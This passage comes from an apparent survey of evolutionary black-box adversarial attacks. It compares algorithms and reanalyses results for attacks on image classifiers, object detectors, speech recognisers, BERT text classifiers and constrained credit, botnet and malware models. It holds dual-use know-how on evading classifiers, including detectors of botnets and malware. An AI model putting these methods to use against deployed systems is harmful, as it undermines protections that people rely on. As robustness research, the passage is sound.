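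2. **Thinning.** The attack divides the changed values into 1,000 groups. In each group in turn, it resets about three quarters of the values to the original and keeps this reset if the labels remain as intended.
3. **Division.** It divides the remaining changes into 50 groups. For each group, it creates 20 random masks, improves them by differential evolution without crossover, and applies the best mask before moving to the next group.
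4. **Repetition.** It divides the changes again into a larger number of groups and continues until it has used 10,000 queries.

A mask's score is the l2 norm of the complete perturbation if the labels are as intended, and infinity otherwise. This is a constrained single-objective search that returns one perturbation rather than a Pareto front.

The mask values start as zeros and ones, but the differential evolution formula can produce other values. With F = 0.4, a mask value can become 1 + 0.4 × (0 − 1) = 0.6, which shrinks a change by 40% instead of removing it. Because the masks only rescale the starting change, this stage cannot change pixels that the first step did not change. This restriction makes the search easier, but a poor starting change limits how good the result can be.

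Grouping suits the task of reducing a perturbation's size. The squared l2 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the squared norms of its groups, so shrinking one group always shrinks the whole perturbation. However, the groups can interact in their effect on the model's output. Removing either of two groups may be harmless, while removing both brings the hidden label back. Chen and colleagues therefore work through the groups in turn and test every mask together with the current state of all other groups.

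Grouping also lets differential evolution search more dimensions. Without crossover, 20 masks for the whole image span at most 19 dimensions. With 50 groups, each population can search up to 19 dimensions of its own, or 950 in total, and the next pass starts with new random masks. However, each group needs at least 40 queries per pass, 20 for the first masks and 20 for one round of new ones. A pass over 50 groups therefore takes at least 2,000 queries. A pass over 200 groups takes at least 8,000, which leaves little of the budget for a second pass.

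Chen and colleagues attacked two models, using 100 images from each of two photo collections, VOC 2007 and VOC 2012. An attack counted as successful only if the l2 norm of the perturbation stayed below about 38.8. ML-LBA is the best earlier attack of this kind.

| Version | ML-GCN, 2007 | ML-GCN, 2012 | ML-LIW, 2007 | ML-LIW, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-CoE, 25 groups | 78% | 89% | 64% | 76% |
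| MLA-CoE, 50 groups | 81% | 91% | 66% | 73% |
| MLA-CoE, 100 groups | 76% | 88% | 57% | 71% |
| MLA-CoE, 200 groups | 66% | 79% | 42% | 53% |
| MLA-CoE, 50 groups, no thinning | 78% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| ML-LBA | 41% | 51% | 33% | 30% |

MLA-CoE succeeded about twice as often as ML-LBA. A larger query budget may explain part of the difference, because the query counter in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode starts only after thinning, which takes about 1,000 queries. But an extra tenth of the budget is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

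Thinning raised the success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points with 50 groups. With 25 groups it added nothing on ML-GCN, where the version without thinning succeeded on 81% and 90% of the images in the two collections. Increasing the number of groups during the search made little difference on ML-GCN. On ML-LIW, increasing the number from an initial 50 raised success from 61% to 66% for VOC 2007 and from 65% to 73% for VOC 2012. With 75 groups, however, keeping the number fixed did better on three of the four combinations of model and collection and equally well on the fourth.

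Chen and colleagues conclude that cooperative coevolution is better than traditional evolutionary algorithms for this task, but every version they tested divided the variables into at least 25 groups. In three of the four combinations, successful perturbations were smaller on average with 25 groups than with 50, so the best number of groups could be lower than 25. Without a run using a single group, it is not clear that dividing the variables helps at all.

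The object detector weakens the black-box assumption because the attacker has to train it on images with the same 20 labels as the target. But it does not explain the advantage over ML-LBA, since Chen and colleagues gave every attack the same kind of start.

### Whether large images need a specialised algorithm

Wang and colleagues conclude from LMOA that traditional MOEAs are not very suitable for high-resolution images, but PICA's developers say that any MOEA will work once the number of variables is small enough. They show this with plain NSGA-II. Jie Wang, Zhaoxia Yin and Jing Jiang worked on both attacks, which were tested on the same target models with the same number of queries and had almost the same success rates.

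PICA is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a successful attack on a large image needs a specialised algorithm. It does not show that NSGA-II finds equally small perturbations, because PICA's developers give no average sizes. The two conclusions would both be correct if NSGA-II could handle the number of variables that PICA leaves but not the larger number that LMOA leaves. That is possible but would be surprising, since the checkerboard only halves the number of variables.

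The case for specialised selection rules is weaker than for specialised variation. MOEA/PSL selects survivors like NSGA-II, and PAMEA selects them like SPEA2. Both differ from those algorithms in how they choose the variables to change. MoCo-EA and MLA-CoE do not search for a front, so their results provide little evidence about multi-objective selection. SA-MOO is the clearest case in which a different selection rule made an attack work, but its rule ranks success above size and does not preserve a front.

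A fairly small experiment could largely settle whether NSGA-II can match MOEA/PSL when the search is limited to salient pixels. It would run both algorithms on the same images, once with all pixels and once with only the salient ones, using the same scaled starting population and number of queries, and compare the smallest successful attacks and the hypervolumes. If NSGA-II caught up with fewer variables, attackers could use the simpler algorithm.

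The experiment should also include a version that perturbs the same number of pixels but picks them at random. Wang and colleagues and PICA's developers compared the attention map only with no map, which changes both the number of pixels and their location. If random pixels worked as well, the benefit would come from the smaller search, and the attacker would not need a second classifier. If they worked much worse, the map would be providing information about the target, and part of the attack's success would come from the second classifier rather than from evolutionary search.

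## Measured comparisons between algorithms

A comparison of selection rules is informative only if every algorithm attacks the same images and produces new candidates the same way. Bartlett and colleagues set out to compare five algorithms under these conditions. Comparisons with other kinds of black-box attack are much rougher, because researchers use different models, limits and measures of size.

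### Five algorithms with the same operators

All five algorithms used the list encoding described earlier, with its operators for adding, deleting and recolouring pixels. GADE minimises only the margin, while the other four (NSGA-II, NSGA-III, AGE-MOEA and MOEA/D) also minimise the number of changed pixels.

Bartlett and colleagues attacked 150 ImageNet photographs on five networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and three ResNets). They ran each algorithm ten times per image and network, or 7,500 runs per algorithm. Each run had a population of 20 and lasted at most 600 generations, or about 12,000 queries. It stopped 20 generations after its first success. From each multi-objective run, they took the successful attack that changed the fewest pixels.

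GADE changed the predicted label significantly more reliably than the other four algorithms. MOEA/D matched GADE's median success rate of 100% but failed more often on some images. NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels. GADE changed the second fewest, although it was the only algorithm not set to limit that number, followed by NSGA-III and then AGE-MOEA. MOEA/D changed significantly more pixels than all the others.

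The encoding and the stopping rule probably explain why GADE did so well. A list starts with one or two pixels and grows by a few per generation, and the run ends soon after the label changes. An algorithm that succeeds quickly therefore adds few pixels, even if its objective does not penalize them.

The choice of images makes the success rates harder to interpret. Bartlett and colleagues used one photograph per class, keeping only those that VGG-19 classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. This excludes the easiest and hardest images for VGG-19, but the other four networks may have classified the same photographs with more or less confidence, or misclassified them. A run counted as a success if the network's predicted label changed from the original, so an attack on an image that was already misclassified could have succeeded by correcting the label. All five algorithms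 were tested on the same images, so the choice of images affects the rates more than the ranking.

### What the second objective costs

An earlier study gives more detailed numbers. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, compared the single-objective search with a version that selects by dominance, using 50 images and at most 400 generations. These are the averages for VGG-16:

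| | One objective | Two objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 67 | 54 |
| Generations | 32 | 90 |
| Queries (20 per generation) | 640 | 1,800 |
| Run time in seconds | 176 | 547 |

Adding the second objective reduced the number of changed pixels by 13 per image, or 19%, but nearly tripled the number of queries. Across all five networks, the two-objective search changed significantly fewer pixels in 170 of the 250 combinations of image and network, and significantly more in one. However, its success rate was significantly lower in 49 combinations and never significantly higher.

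The 2023 study also included BMI-FGSM, an attack that uses differential evolution to estimate the direction of the gradient. It succeeded on only 11 of the 50 images, although *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020), which introduced it, reports 100% success. The low rate is weak evidence against the method, because Bartlett and colleagues ran it with 20 candidates instead of the hundreds it normally uses. The image preprocessing also seems to have been wrong for the network, since the network labelled a grey fox as a garbage truck before the attack began and one of the 11 successes took zero generations.

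BMI-FGSM changed 8,872 pixels on average, but the number of changed pixels is an unsuitable measure for an attack designed to change many pixels slightly. The comparison between the one-objective and two-objective searches is more reliable because both use the same encoding, operators and code.

### Cleaning up a finished attack

In the 2024 study, Bartlett and colleagues also tested a simple way to shrink an attack after the search:

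1. Pick a changed pixel at random.
2. Move its colour towards the original in steps of 20%, querying the network after each step.
3. If the original label returns, undo the last step and pick another pixel. If the pixel reaches its original colour, remove it from the list.
4. Stop after 30 failures in a row.

The reported results are for one photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel. Colour difference is the sum of all changes to the red, green and blue values, which each range from 0 to 255.

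| Algorithm | Pixels before | Pixels after | Colour difference before | Colour difference after | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADE | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 | 47 |
| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 4,875 | 1,268 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 12,884 | 2,692 | 102 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 | 7,739 |

The clean-up removed 89% of GADE's changed pixels, 87.5% of NSGA-II's and 99.95% of MOEA/D's. For NSGA-II, the paper's text gives reductions of 40% in changed pixels and 42.86% in colour difference, but its table gives 87.5% and 88%.

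These reductions show that none of the searches had converged. If NSGA-II had reached the front, no procedure could have found a working 2-pixel attack where NSGA-II had found a 16-pixel one, unless the smaller attack had a worse margin. It could have, because the clean-up preserves only the wrong label, not the confidence in it. But Bartlett and colleagues selected the smallest working attack whatever its margin, so they would still have chosen the 2-pixel attack.

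Part of the reduction in colour difference comes from undoing the operators' tendency to produce black pixels. If all three candidates in the recolouring formula leave a pixel unchanged, it counts as black in each, and the formula gives black again (0 + 0.8 × (0 − 0) = 0). Bartlett and colleagues added the clean-up because they noticed that their masks tended towards black pixels, which are easy to see in a bright image.

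The spaniel may also have been an easy case. ImageNet has many dog breed classes, so a small perturbation may be enough to change the predicted breed.

### Shrinking during the search or afterwards

GADE and MOEA/D were far behind NSGA-II before the clean-up, but afterwards all three had attacks of two or three pixels, and MOEA/D's had the smallest colour difference. On this image, finding any working attack and then shrinking it was nearly as good as optimising both goals from the start. Williams and Li built the same order of priorities into SA-MOO.

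Shrinking an attack after the search takes few queries only if the attack is already fairly small. Restoring one pixel takes about five steps, so removing 6,095 pixels took roughly 30,000 queries, more than twice the query budget of the longest search. GADE's clean-up took 85 repetitions, or at most about 425 queries. Resetting pixels in groups, as MLA-CoE does in its thinning step, would probably greatly reduce the number of queries needed to clean up a large attack.

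For finding a single small attack, running GADE and then a clean-up looks like a better use of queries than adding a second objective. In the 2023 study, the second objective took about 1,160 extra queries per image and made the attack 13 pixels smaller. On the spaniel, the clean-up removed 25 pixels from GADE's attack with about a third as many extra queries. However, these numbers come from different images and studies, and NSGA-II still had the smallest attacks after the clean-up across the whole 2024 study. A fair test would give both approaches the same total number of queries.

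### Why MOEA/D changed so many pixels

The scaling of the objectives is an obvious possible explanation. As the earlier example with perturbations P and Q showed, dividing the pixel count by the size of the image leaves the count with almost no influence on MOEA/D's scores. Bartlett and colleagues say that they normalised the objectives to set the search directions, but they don't say how the pixel count enters each subproblem's score.

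Scaling cannot fully explain why MOEA/D changed 6,098 pixels on the spaniel, though. At worst, scaling would remove the pixel count's influence and leave MOEA/D minimising only the margin. GADE minimises only the margin, and it changed 28 pixels on the same image.

The operators as described can hardly produce a list of 6,098 pixels. They add pixels a third of the time, and each addition inserts at most two pixels on average. A full run of 600 generations creates 12,000 candidates, about 4,000 of them by addition, so the run adds at most about 8,000 pixels in total. A single candidate would have to inherit about three quarters of these to reach 6,098. MOEA/D also needed markedly fewer generations than the other multi-objective algorithms, which makes such a list even less likely.

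The lists may therefore have grown in some other way, for example through a crossover step that merges two parents' lists and can nearly double their length at once. Someone could test this guess by recording the length of each list while running the released code. If the guess is right, MOEA/D did not use quite the same operators as the others, and its poor result is only weak evidence against decomposition.

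The stopping rule also limited how many pixels the search could remove, because it ended a run 20 generations after the first success. The delete operator removes one pixel at a time, and 20 generations create about 400 candidates. Even if every candidate deleted a pixel from the same list, more than 5,600 of the 6,098 pixels would remain. The clean-up of NSGA-II's attack suggests that the rule limited the other algorithms too.

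The small population also puts all four multi-objective algorithms at a disadvantage, because they have to spread 20 candidates along a front on which many solutions do not fool the model, while GADE can use all 20 to find a first success. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that a larger population or more generations might help in the runs that failed. Repeating the study with populations of 20 and 100 and the same number of queries would show how much of GADE's advantage comes from the small population.

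MOEA/D's long run times are more likely due to evaluating candidates one after another than to the selection step, which is the explanation Bartlett and colleagues give. Selecting among 20 candidates takes very little computation, but evaluating them one at a time is slower than sending all 20 images to the graphics processor together, as NSGA-II can. Building images from lists with thousands of entries also takes time.

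### Consensus-based optimisation

Single-objective attacks have developed separately, and one of the newer ones also uses a population. Roith and colleagues applied consensus-based optimisation (CBO) to adversarial attacks and compared it with several older methods. CBO first calculates a weighted average of the candidates x₁ to x_N, called the consensus point:

c = Σ xₙ · exp(−α f(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−α f(xₙ))

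Here f is the loss to be minimised, and a larger α gives the best candidates more weight. Suppose two candidates change a colour value by 0.02 and 0.04, with losses of 1 and 0, and α is 2. Their weights are 0.135 and 1, so the consensus point changes the value by about 0.038, close to the better candidate's 0.04.

Every candidate then moves towards the consensus point, with random noise added. The noise in each variable is proportional to the candidate's distance from the consensus point in that variable, so the steps shrink as the candidates converge. Unlike differential evolution without crossover, CBO can leave the span of its starting population, because the noise is independent for each variable. But if all candidates have the same value for a variable, both the movement and the noise are zero, so the search cannot change that value.

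The main competitor was the natural evolution strategy (NES), which keeps a single point, evaluates about 50 noisy copies of it, estimates the gradient from their losses and takes a step. Roith and colleagues proved that NES and consensus hopping, a simplified form of consensus-based optimization (CBO), both approximate gradient steps when the number of samples is very large. NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically in the experiments, but full CBO behaved differently.

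The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per image, including failed runs.

| Attack | CBO | NES |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 494 | 100%, 1,823 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 98.5%, 561 | 98.4%, 1,510 |
| ImageNet, targeted, Inception-v3 | 96.5%, 16,185 | 98.3%, 10,452 |
| ImageNet, targeted, VGG-16 | 99.8%, 3,595 | 99.9%, 4,668 |
| ImageNet, coarse waves, Inception-v3 | 19.6%, 8,243 | 68.7%, 5,443 |
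| ImageNet, one pixel, Inception-v3 | 7.5%, 9,325 | 2.5%, 9,835 |

The attacks in the first four rows have an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The three of these on ImageNet search on a coarse grid to reduce the number of variables. The attack with coarse waves has 2,352 variables and an l2 limit of 3.

Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO does well in easy settings and badly in hard ones. They suggest that solutions to the hard attacks lie near the edge of the allowed region, while averages of candidates always lie inside it. This account fits the targeted attack on Inception-v3 and the attack with coarse waves. It fits the one-pixel attack in the last row less well, since that is the hardest task in the table and CBO succeeded three times as often as NES.

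A better explanation for the one-pixel result may be that the loss jumps as the pixel's position changes, so estimated gradients help little. Differential evolution, which also does not estimate gradients, succeeded on 71 of the same 1,000 images, four fewer than CBO. The one-pixel test therefore supports using a population for sparse attacks but gives no reason to prefer CBO to differential evolution.

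### Queries, success and size side by side

The next table compares multi-objective searches with single-objective attacks. All are untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and all but SA-MOO and LMOA stop at or soon after the first success.

| Attack | Type of search | Model | Queries per image | Success | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-based search (2023) | Two objectives | VGG-16 | 1,800 | All images, but not in every run | 54 pixels |
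| The same with one objective | Differential evolution | VGG-16 | 640 | 100% | 67 pixels |
| SA-MOO | Success first, then size | ResNet50 | 5,000 (full budget) | 97.6% | 131 pixels |
| LMOA | Two objectives | ResNet-101 | 10,000 (full budget) | 100% | l2 norm of 3.96 |
| Square Attack | Random search | Inception-v3 | 197 | 99.7% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
| CBO | Population with consensus point | Inception-v3 | 417 | 98.5% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
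| SignHunter | Estimates gradient signs | Inception-v3 | 471 | 99.0% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
| CMA-ES | Evolution strategy | Inception-v3 | 630 | 99.2% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
| Bandits | Gradient estimation | Inception-v3 | 1,117 | 95.4% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
| NES | Gradient estimation | Inception-v3 | 1,388 | 98.4% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |
| ZOO | Gradient estimation | Inception-v3 | 16,800 | 98.9% | l-infinity up to 0.05 |

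The last seven rows come from Roith and colleagues, who ran CBO and NES themselves and copied the other numbers from earlier papers. The budget was 10,000 queries per image, but ZOO's average is higher, so its budget must have been larger.

Within these seven rows, the query counts are averages over successful runs only, which favours attacks that fail on difficult images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises Square Attack's average to about 230, SignHunter's to 570 and CMA-ES's to 700. Bandits rises to about 1,530, slightly above NES, although its average in the table is lower. The effect is extreme in the one-pixel test, where a simple evolution strategy needed 32 queries per success on Inception-v3, against 1,131 for CBO, but succeeded on 4.3% of the images instead of 7.5%. Over all runs, it used slightly more queries than CBO.

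The first four rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because changing 54 pixels strongly and changing every pixel by up to 0.05 are different tasks, neither a special case of the other. LMOA's success rate also includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. Even so, the single-objective attacks clearly use fewer queries. Most need a few hundred to find one adversarial example within a fixed limit, while the multi-objective searches use between 1,800 and 10,000. The same pattern holds for sparse attacks, where Sparse-RS needs few queries.

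The multi-objective searches return a front for their extra queries, but repeating a fast attack with several limits can also produce one. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, tested a genetic algorithm called QuEry Attack at four l-infinity limits. These are the results for Inception-v3 on 200 ImageNet images, with the median number of queries:

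| Limit (out of 255) | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 |
| 18 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 8 |
| 12 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 |
| 6 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |

The four medians for QuEry Attack add up to 301 queries, so a tester could get four points on the trade-off between success and size for a typical image with a small fraction of the queries LMOA uses. Very small size limits would take many more queries, and a multi-objective search becomes more attractive if the tester wants dozens of points or has three or more objectives. But for a rough curve with two objectives, repeated single-objective attacks are a strong baseline, and the studies of multi-objective attacks discussed so far do not include it.

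### How far to trust the baselines

In the Square Attack column, the success rate is lower at a limit of 12 than at 6. This should not happen in a search that works properly, because every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The problem is worse on CIFAR-10, where success on Inception-v3 falls from 95.5% at a limit of 6 to 89.5% at 24. On ImageNet, Lapid and colleagues allowed 84,000 queries, while the original Square Attack paper reports 99.7% success with only 10,000 at a limit close to 12. Lapid and colleagues' version of the baseline came from a public software library and probably had settings or errors that weakened it.

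They also compared QuEry Attack with AdversarialPSO, a particle swarm method. Technical problems prevented them from running AdversarialPSO on every model, so for ImageNet they ran it only on Inception-v3 and repeated those numbers for the other two networks. Only the Inception-v3 comparison is valid. At a limit of 12, QuEry Attack succeeded on 100% of the images with a median of 22 queries. AdversarialPSO succeeded on 97% with a median of 102.

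Roith and colleagues had similar trouble reproducing the results of an attack that changes one wave pattern at a time. The original paper reports 97.8% success with 1,283 queries on Inception-v3, but when they ran its code they got 86.9% with 2,112 queries. The average l2 norm also rose from 3.1 to 4.6. They suspect a difference in set-up, such as the choice of images. This gap of 11 percentage points is larger than most of the gaps between different methods in the table of attacks, so small differences between rows copied from separate papers are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

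### The shape of the perturbation

The choice of perturbation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Roith and colleagues tested CBO on Inception-v3 with different kinds of perturbation under the same l-infinity limit:

| Perturbation | Success | Average queries, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 98.5% | 561 |
| Fixed number of squares with variable size and position | 79.1% | 2,388 |
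| Random squares added during the search | 98.8% | 344 |

The version that used the most queries took seven times as many as the version that used the fewest. NES took 2.7 times as many queries as CBO on the coarse grid. The version with random squares came close to Square Attack, which adds squares in much the same way but without using a population.

QuEry Attack provides similar evidence. It starts with 70 images covered in vertical stripes and later adds random squares, both ideas from Square Attack. At limits of 12 and above, the median attack on Inception-v3 succeeded within the first 70 queries, before any selection or crossover. Lapid and colleagues also stress the importance of the starting patterns. At a limit of 6, where the attack needs some evolutionary search, its median query count was slightly higher than Square Attack's on Inception-v3 and slightly lower on the other two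 networks.

Stripes and squares work well because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters, are especially sensitive to them. All the networks in these comparisons are convolutional. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, may have different weaknesses, but Lapid and colleagues left testing them to future work. The ranking could change on transformers, particularly for attacks that are fast because they use stripes and squares.

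## Attacks on detectors, speech, text, tables and language models

The attacks described so far try to change the label a model gives an image. Other models return bounding boxes, sentences or actions, and other inputs, such as text and tables, must satisfy constraints that pixels do not. In these cases an attacker needs new objectives and often new variables, but can keep much the same algorithm.

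| Target | Variables | Objectives | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | About 700,000 colour values (half a photograph) | Size of the change, damage to the detections, distance from the objects | NSGA-II |
| Speech recogniser | 32,000 sound samples (two seconds) | Transcription error, similarity of the sound | NSGA-II or a simpler genetic algorithm |
| Classifier of spoken commands | 16,000 sound samples (one second) | Mean confidence over time shifts, its standard deviation, similarity of the sound | MOEA/D |
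| Text classifier | One choice per word | Fooling the model, number of replaced words | HydraText |
| Credit-risk model | 28 fields | Confidence, size of the change, broken rules | A variant of NSGA-III |
| Botnet detector | 432 fields | The same three | The same variant |

### Object detectors and the butterfly effect

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a size. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, looked for faint changes in one part of a street scene that damage the detections in another part. They used NSGA-II with three objectives:

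- the l2 norm of the perturbation, which should be low
- the overlap between the new boxes and the original ones, which should be low
- the distance between the changed pixels and the objects, which should be high

To calculate the overlap, the attack matches each original box with the new box of the same class that fits it best. It divides the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, then averages the results over all the original boxes. Suppose a detector finds two cars. If one disappears and the other's box shrinks to 80% of its area, the score is (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the original boxes are unchanged.

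This score ignores additional boxes, so a detector that keeps both cars but also reports a pedestrian who does not exist still scores 1. Doan and colleagues show such a pedestrian, but their search did not reward producing one.

The distance objective is also flawed, because the search can raise the score by making the noise stronger without moving it farther from any object. The objective multiplies each changed pixel's distance from the nearest object by the size of the change, then averages over the changed pixels. A change of 20 at a distance of 100 pixels counts as much as a change of 10 at 200 pixels. This mattered less in the main experiment, because Doan and colleagues allowed noise only in the right half of the image and looked for damage in the left half.

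They trained 25 copies each of two detectors and tested every copy on 16 street scenes. YOLOv5 is a convolutional network, while DETR is a transformer, in which any part of the image can directly influence any other. DETR's detections degraded more than YOLOv5's, and under weaker noise. In one scene, faint noise on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while clearly visible noise left YOLOv5's boxes unchanged. In another scene, though, noise on one side made YOLOv5 miss bicycles on the other.

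Each search had 101 candidates and ran for 100 iterations, which is about 10,000 queries. That is one query for every 70 variables, so the search is unlikely to have come close to the smallest effective perturbation for either detector. DETR was easier to disturb than YOLOv5 with this search. A gradient-based attack confined to the same half of the image would show whether YOLOv5 is more robust or only harder to attack with this search.

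### Monocular depth estimation

A monocular depth estimation network predicts the distance to every point in a single photograph, so it has no class label for an attack to change. An attacker can instead minimise the size of the perturbation while maximising the error in the predicted distances, over the whole image or over one object, such as the car ahead.

Because this error can grow gradually, the front need not have a jump like the one in the margin objective, and it has no natural border between failed and working attacks. Placing a car at 42 metres instead of 40 hardly matters, while placing it at 60 could delay braking. A tester can look at the whole front before deciding which errors are dangerous, so this task suits a multi-objective search better than classification does. However, a gradual error also provides useful gradients, so a tester with full access to the network has less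 need for evolutionary search.

### Speech recognition

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, attacked two speech recognition systems, DeepSpeech and Kaldi. One objective is the edit distance between two transcripts, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. An untargeted attack maximises the distance from the original transcript, and a targeted attack minimises the distance from a chosen phrase. The other objective keeps the altered recording similar to the original by comparing their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the spectrum of short slices of sound on a scale based on human hearing.

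The attacker sees only the transcript. A transcript can change a little at a time, unlike a label, so the search can rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

The search starts with 100 noisy copies of the recording. Crossover takes weighted averages of two parents, and mutation adds noise to each sound sample with probability 0.005, or to about 160 of the 32,000 samples in a two-second clip. Averaging makes the sound more similar to the original. If two parents carry independent noise of equal strength, their simple average carries 29% less noise than either parent.

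Khare and colleagues used 100 recordings and at most 50 generations. They report a "word error rate", but the values appear to be the average number of wrong words per recording. For targeted attacks, the table shows the number of words that differ from the chosen phrase.

| Attack | Before | Simpler genetic algorithm | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Untargeted, Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
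| Targeted, DeepSpeech | 5 to 6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Targeted, Kaldi | 5 to 6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The increase of 980% in the paper's abstract is the rise from 0.5 to 5.4 wrong words. Neither algorithm is consistently better. The targeted attacks got close to the chosen phrase but usually did not reach it. (The paper's text gives smaller remaining distances than its table, 1.0 words for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi.)

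In a listening test with 27 people, participants told original and altered recordings apart half of the time, no better than guessing. But 27% of the answers to another question mentioned ticks in the background. Mutation could have caused these, since it changes isolated sound samples. The altered recordings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals. If the added noise is independent of the speech, it has 4% to 6% of the speech's energy, which people can normally hear. The original recordings may have been noisy enough to hide it.

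In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) looked for noise that fools a classifier of ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "right", no matter when the noise starts. They adapted Suzuki and colleagues' formulation for rotated images, testing each candidate at nine time shifts of up to half a second instead of at nine angles. They used MOEA/D to minimise the classifier's mean confidence in the correct command, the standard deviation of that confidence and the change in the sound.

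The commands last one second, so noise that works at every shift from −0.5 to +0.5 seconds can play in a loop. A shift of 0.7 seconds is then the same as one of −0.3 seconds. The attack found such noise for six of the ten commands. It needed a population of 100 and 2,000 generations, or up to 1.8 million queries per recording if each generation replaced every candidate.

Ishida and Ono also provide evidence missing from the rotation experiment. They compared two perturbations for the command "down" that had the same mean confidence. The one with the lower standard deviation worked at every shift, while the other sometimes failed at shifts of about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

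The highest confidence over all shifts would also have distinguished these two. Ishida and Ono rejected that objective because it is not smooth and hides small improvements. The lack of smoothness should not hinder an evolutionary search, but the hidden improvements could. A candidate that improves at eight shifts scores no better if the ninth, the worst one, stays the same.

Needing many queries is typical of attacks in this field. The overview *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes evolutionary attacks on speech recognition as strong but notes that they still need many queries.

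### Text

HydraText, a word-replacement attack by Liu and colleagues, searches over whether to keep each word or replace it with one from a prepared list. For a 20-word review with ten alternatives per word, just 20 choices allow 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, different texts.

When the attacker can see confidences, the first objective is one minus the confidence in the correct label, or 1 if the attack succeeds. The second is still the number of replaced words. Similarity in meaning, measured by a separate language network, only breaks ties. In each generation, HydraText picks one solution and tries replacing another word, restoring an original word, and exchanging one replacement for a different one, which takes at most three queries.

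Liu and colleagues attacked 15 combinations of model and dataset, using 44,237 texts in total. For BERT, a widely used language network, each entry in the table gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. The particle swarm is a single-objective, population-based search, and TextFooler is a greedy method that replaces the most important words first.

| Dataset | HydraText | Particle swarm | TextFooler |
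|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 100%, 3.7%, 1,324 | 99.9%, 4.5%, 2,912 | 99.3%, 5.8%, 221 |
| Short film reviews | 86.1%, 10.8%, 272 | 84.6%, 11.2%, 502 | 78.6%, 14.7%, 128 |
| News topics | 75.0%, 11.7%, 1,357 | 66.4%, 13.6%, 5,126 | 57.5%, 12.9%, 338 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 92.2%, 10.3%, 125 | 91.9%, 11.3%, 141 | 88.9%, 11.1%, 69 |

The particle swarm attack is the fairest comparison because it used the same kind of replacement list. HydraText changed fewer words with fewer queries, but the second objective may not be the only reason. HydraText can also restore words, while earlier attacks mostly only replace them. Adding a restoring step to the particle swarm attack would separate the two effects.

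The replacement list also matters a great deal. On news topics, HydraText fooled BERT on 96.3% of the texts when it had only the label, but on 75.0% when it had confidences. Extra information should not make an attack weaker, so the gap probably arose because Liu and colleagues used synonyms in the label-only test and a different kind of list in the other.

Five volunteers judged the sentiment of altered film reviews. About 78% of HydraText's reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 67% for the particle swarm and 63% for GADe, a genetic attack that uses only the predicted labels. The other 22% of HydraText's successes are not really adversarial examples, because human readers also judged the sentiment to have changed. Liu and colleagues mention 400 reviews, but the exact percentages (77.78%, 66.67% and 62.96%) are impossible with 400 reviews per method. They would fit 27 or 135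 reviews per method, so the differences are less certain than they look.

### Tables with domain rules

A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, but a slightly altered loan application may be impossible. In a credit record, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack extends the loan to 60 months, it must also lower the instalment to $222.44 to keep the record consistent.

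In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it. For an equation, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides, here |332.14 − 222.44| = 109.70 before any scaling. For a rule of the form a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b). If a record may satisfy either of two rules, the smaller penalty counts.

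Their attack, MoEvA2, minimises the confidence in the correct class, the l2 norm of the change and the sum of the penalties. It uses R-NSGA-III, a version of NSGA-III that focuses on the area near chosen reference points. The first population consists of copies of the original record, which satisfies all the rules. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than a random start.

An attack succeeds if it fools the model, stays within a size limit and breaks no rule:

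| Model and data | Best alternative attack | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, credit | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest, credit | 0% | 41.51% |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | 0% | 5.41% |
| Random forest, malware | 0% | 39.30% |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 8.50% | 31.89% |

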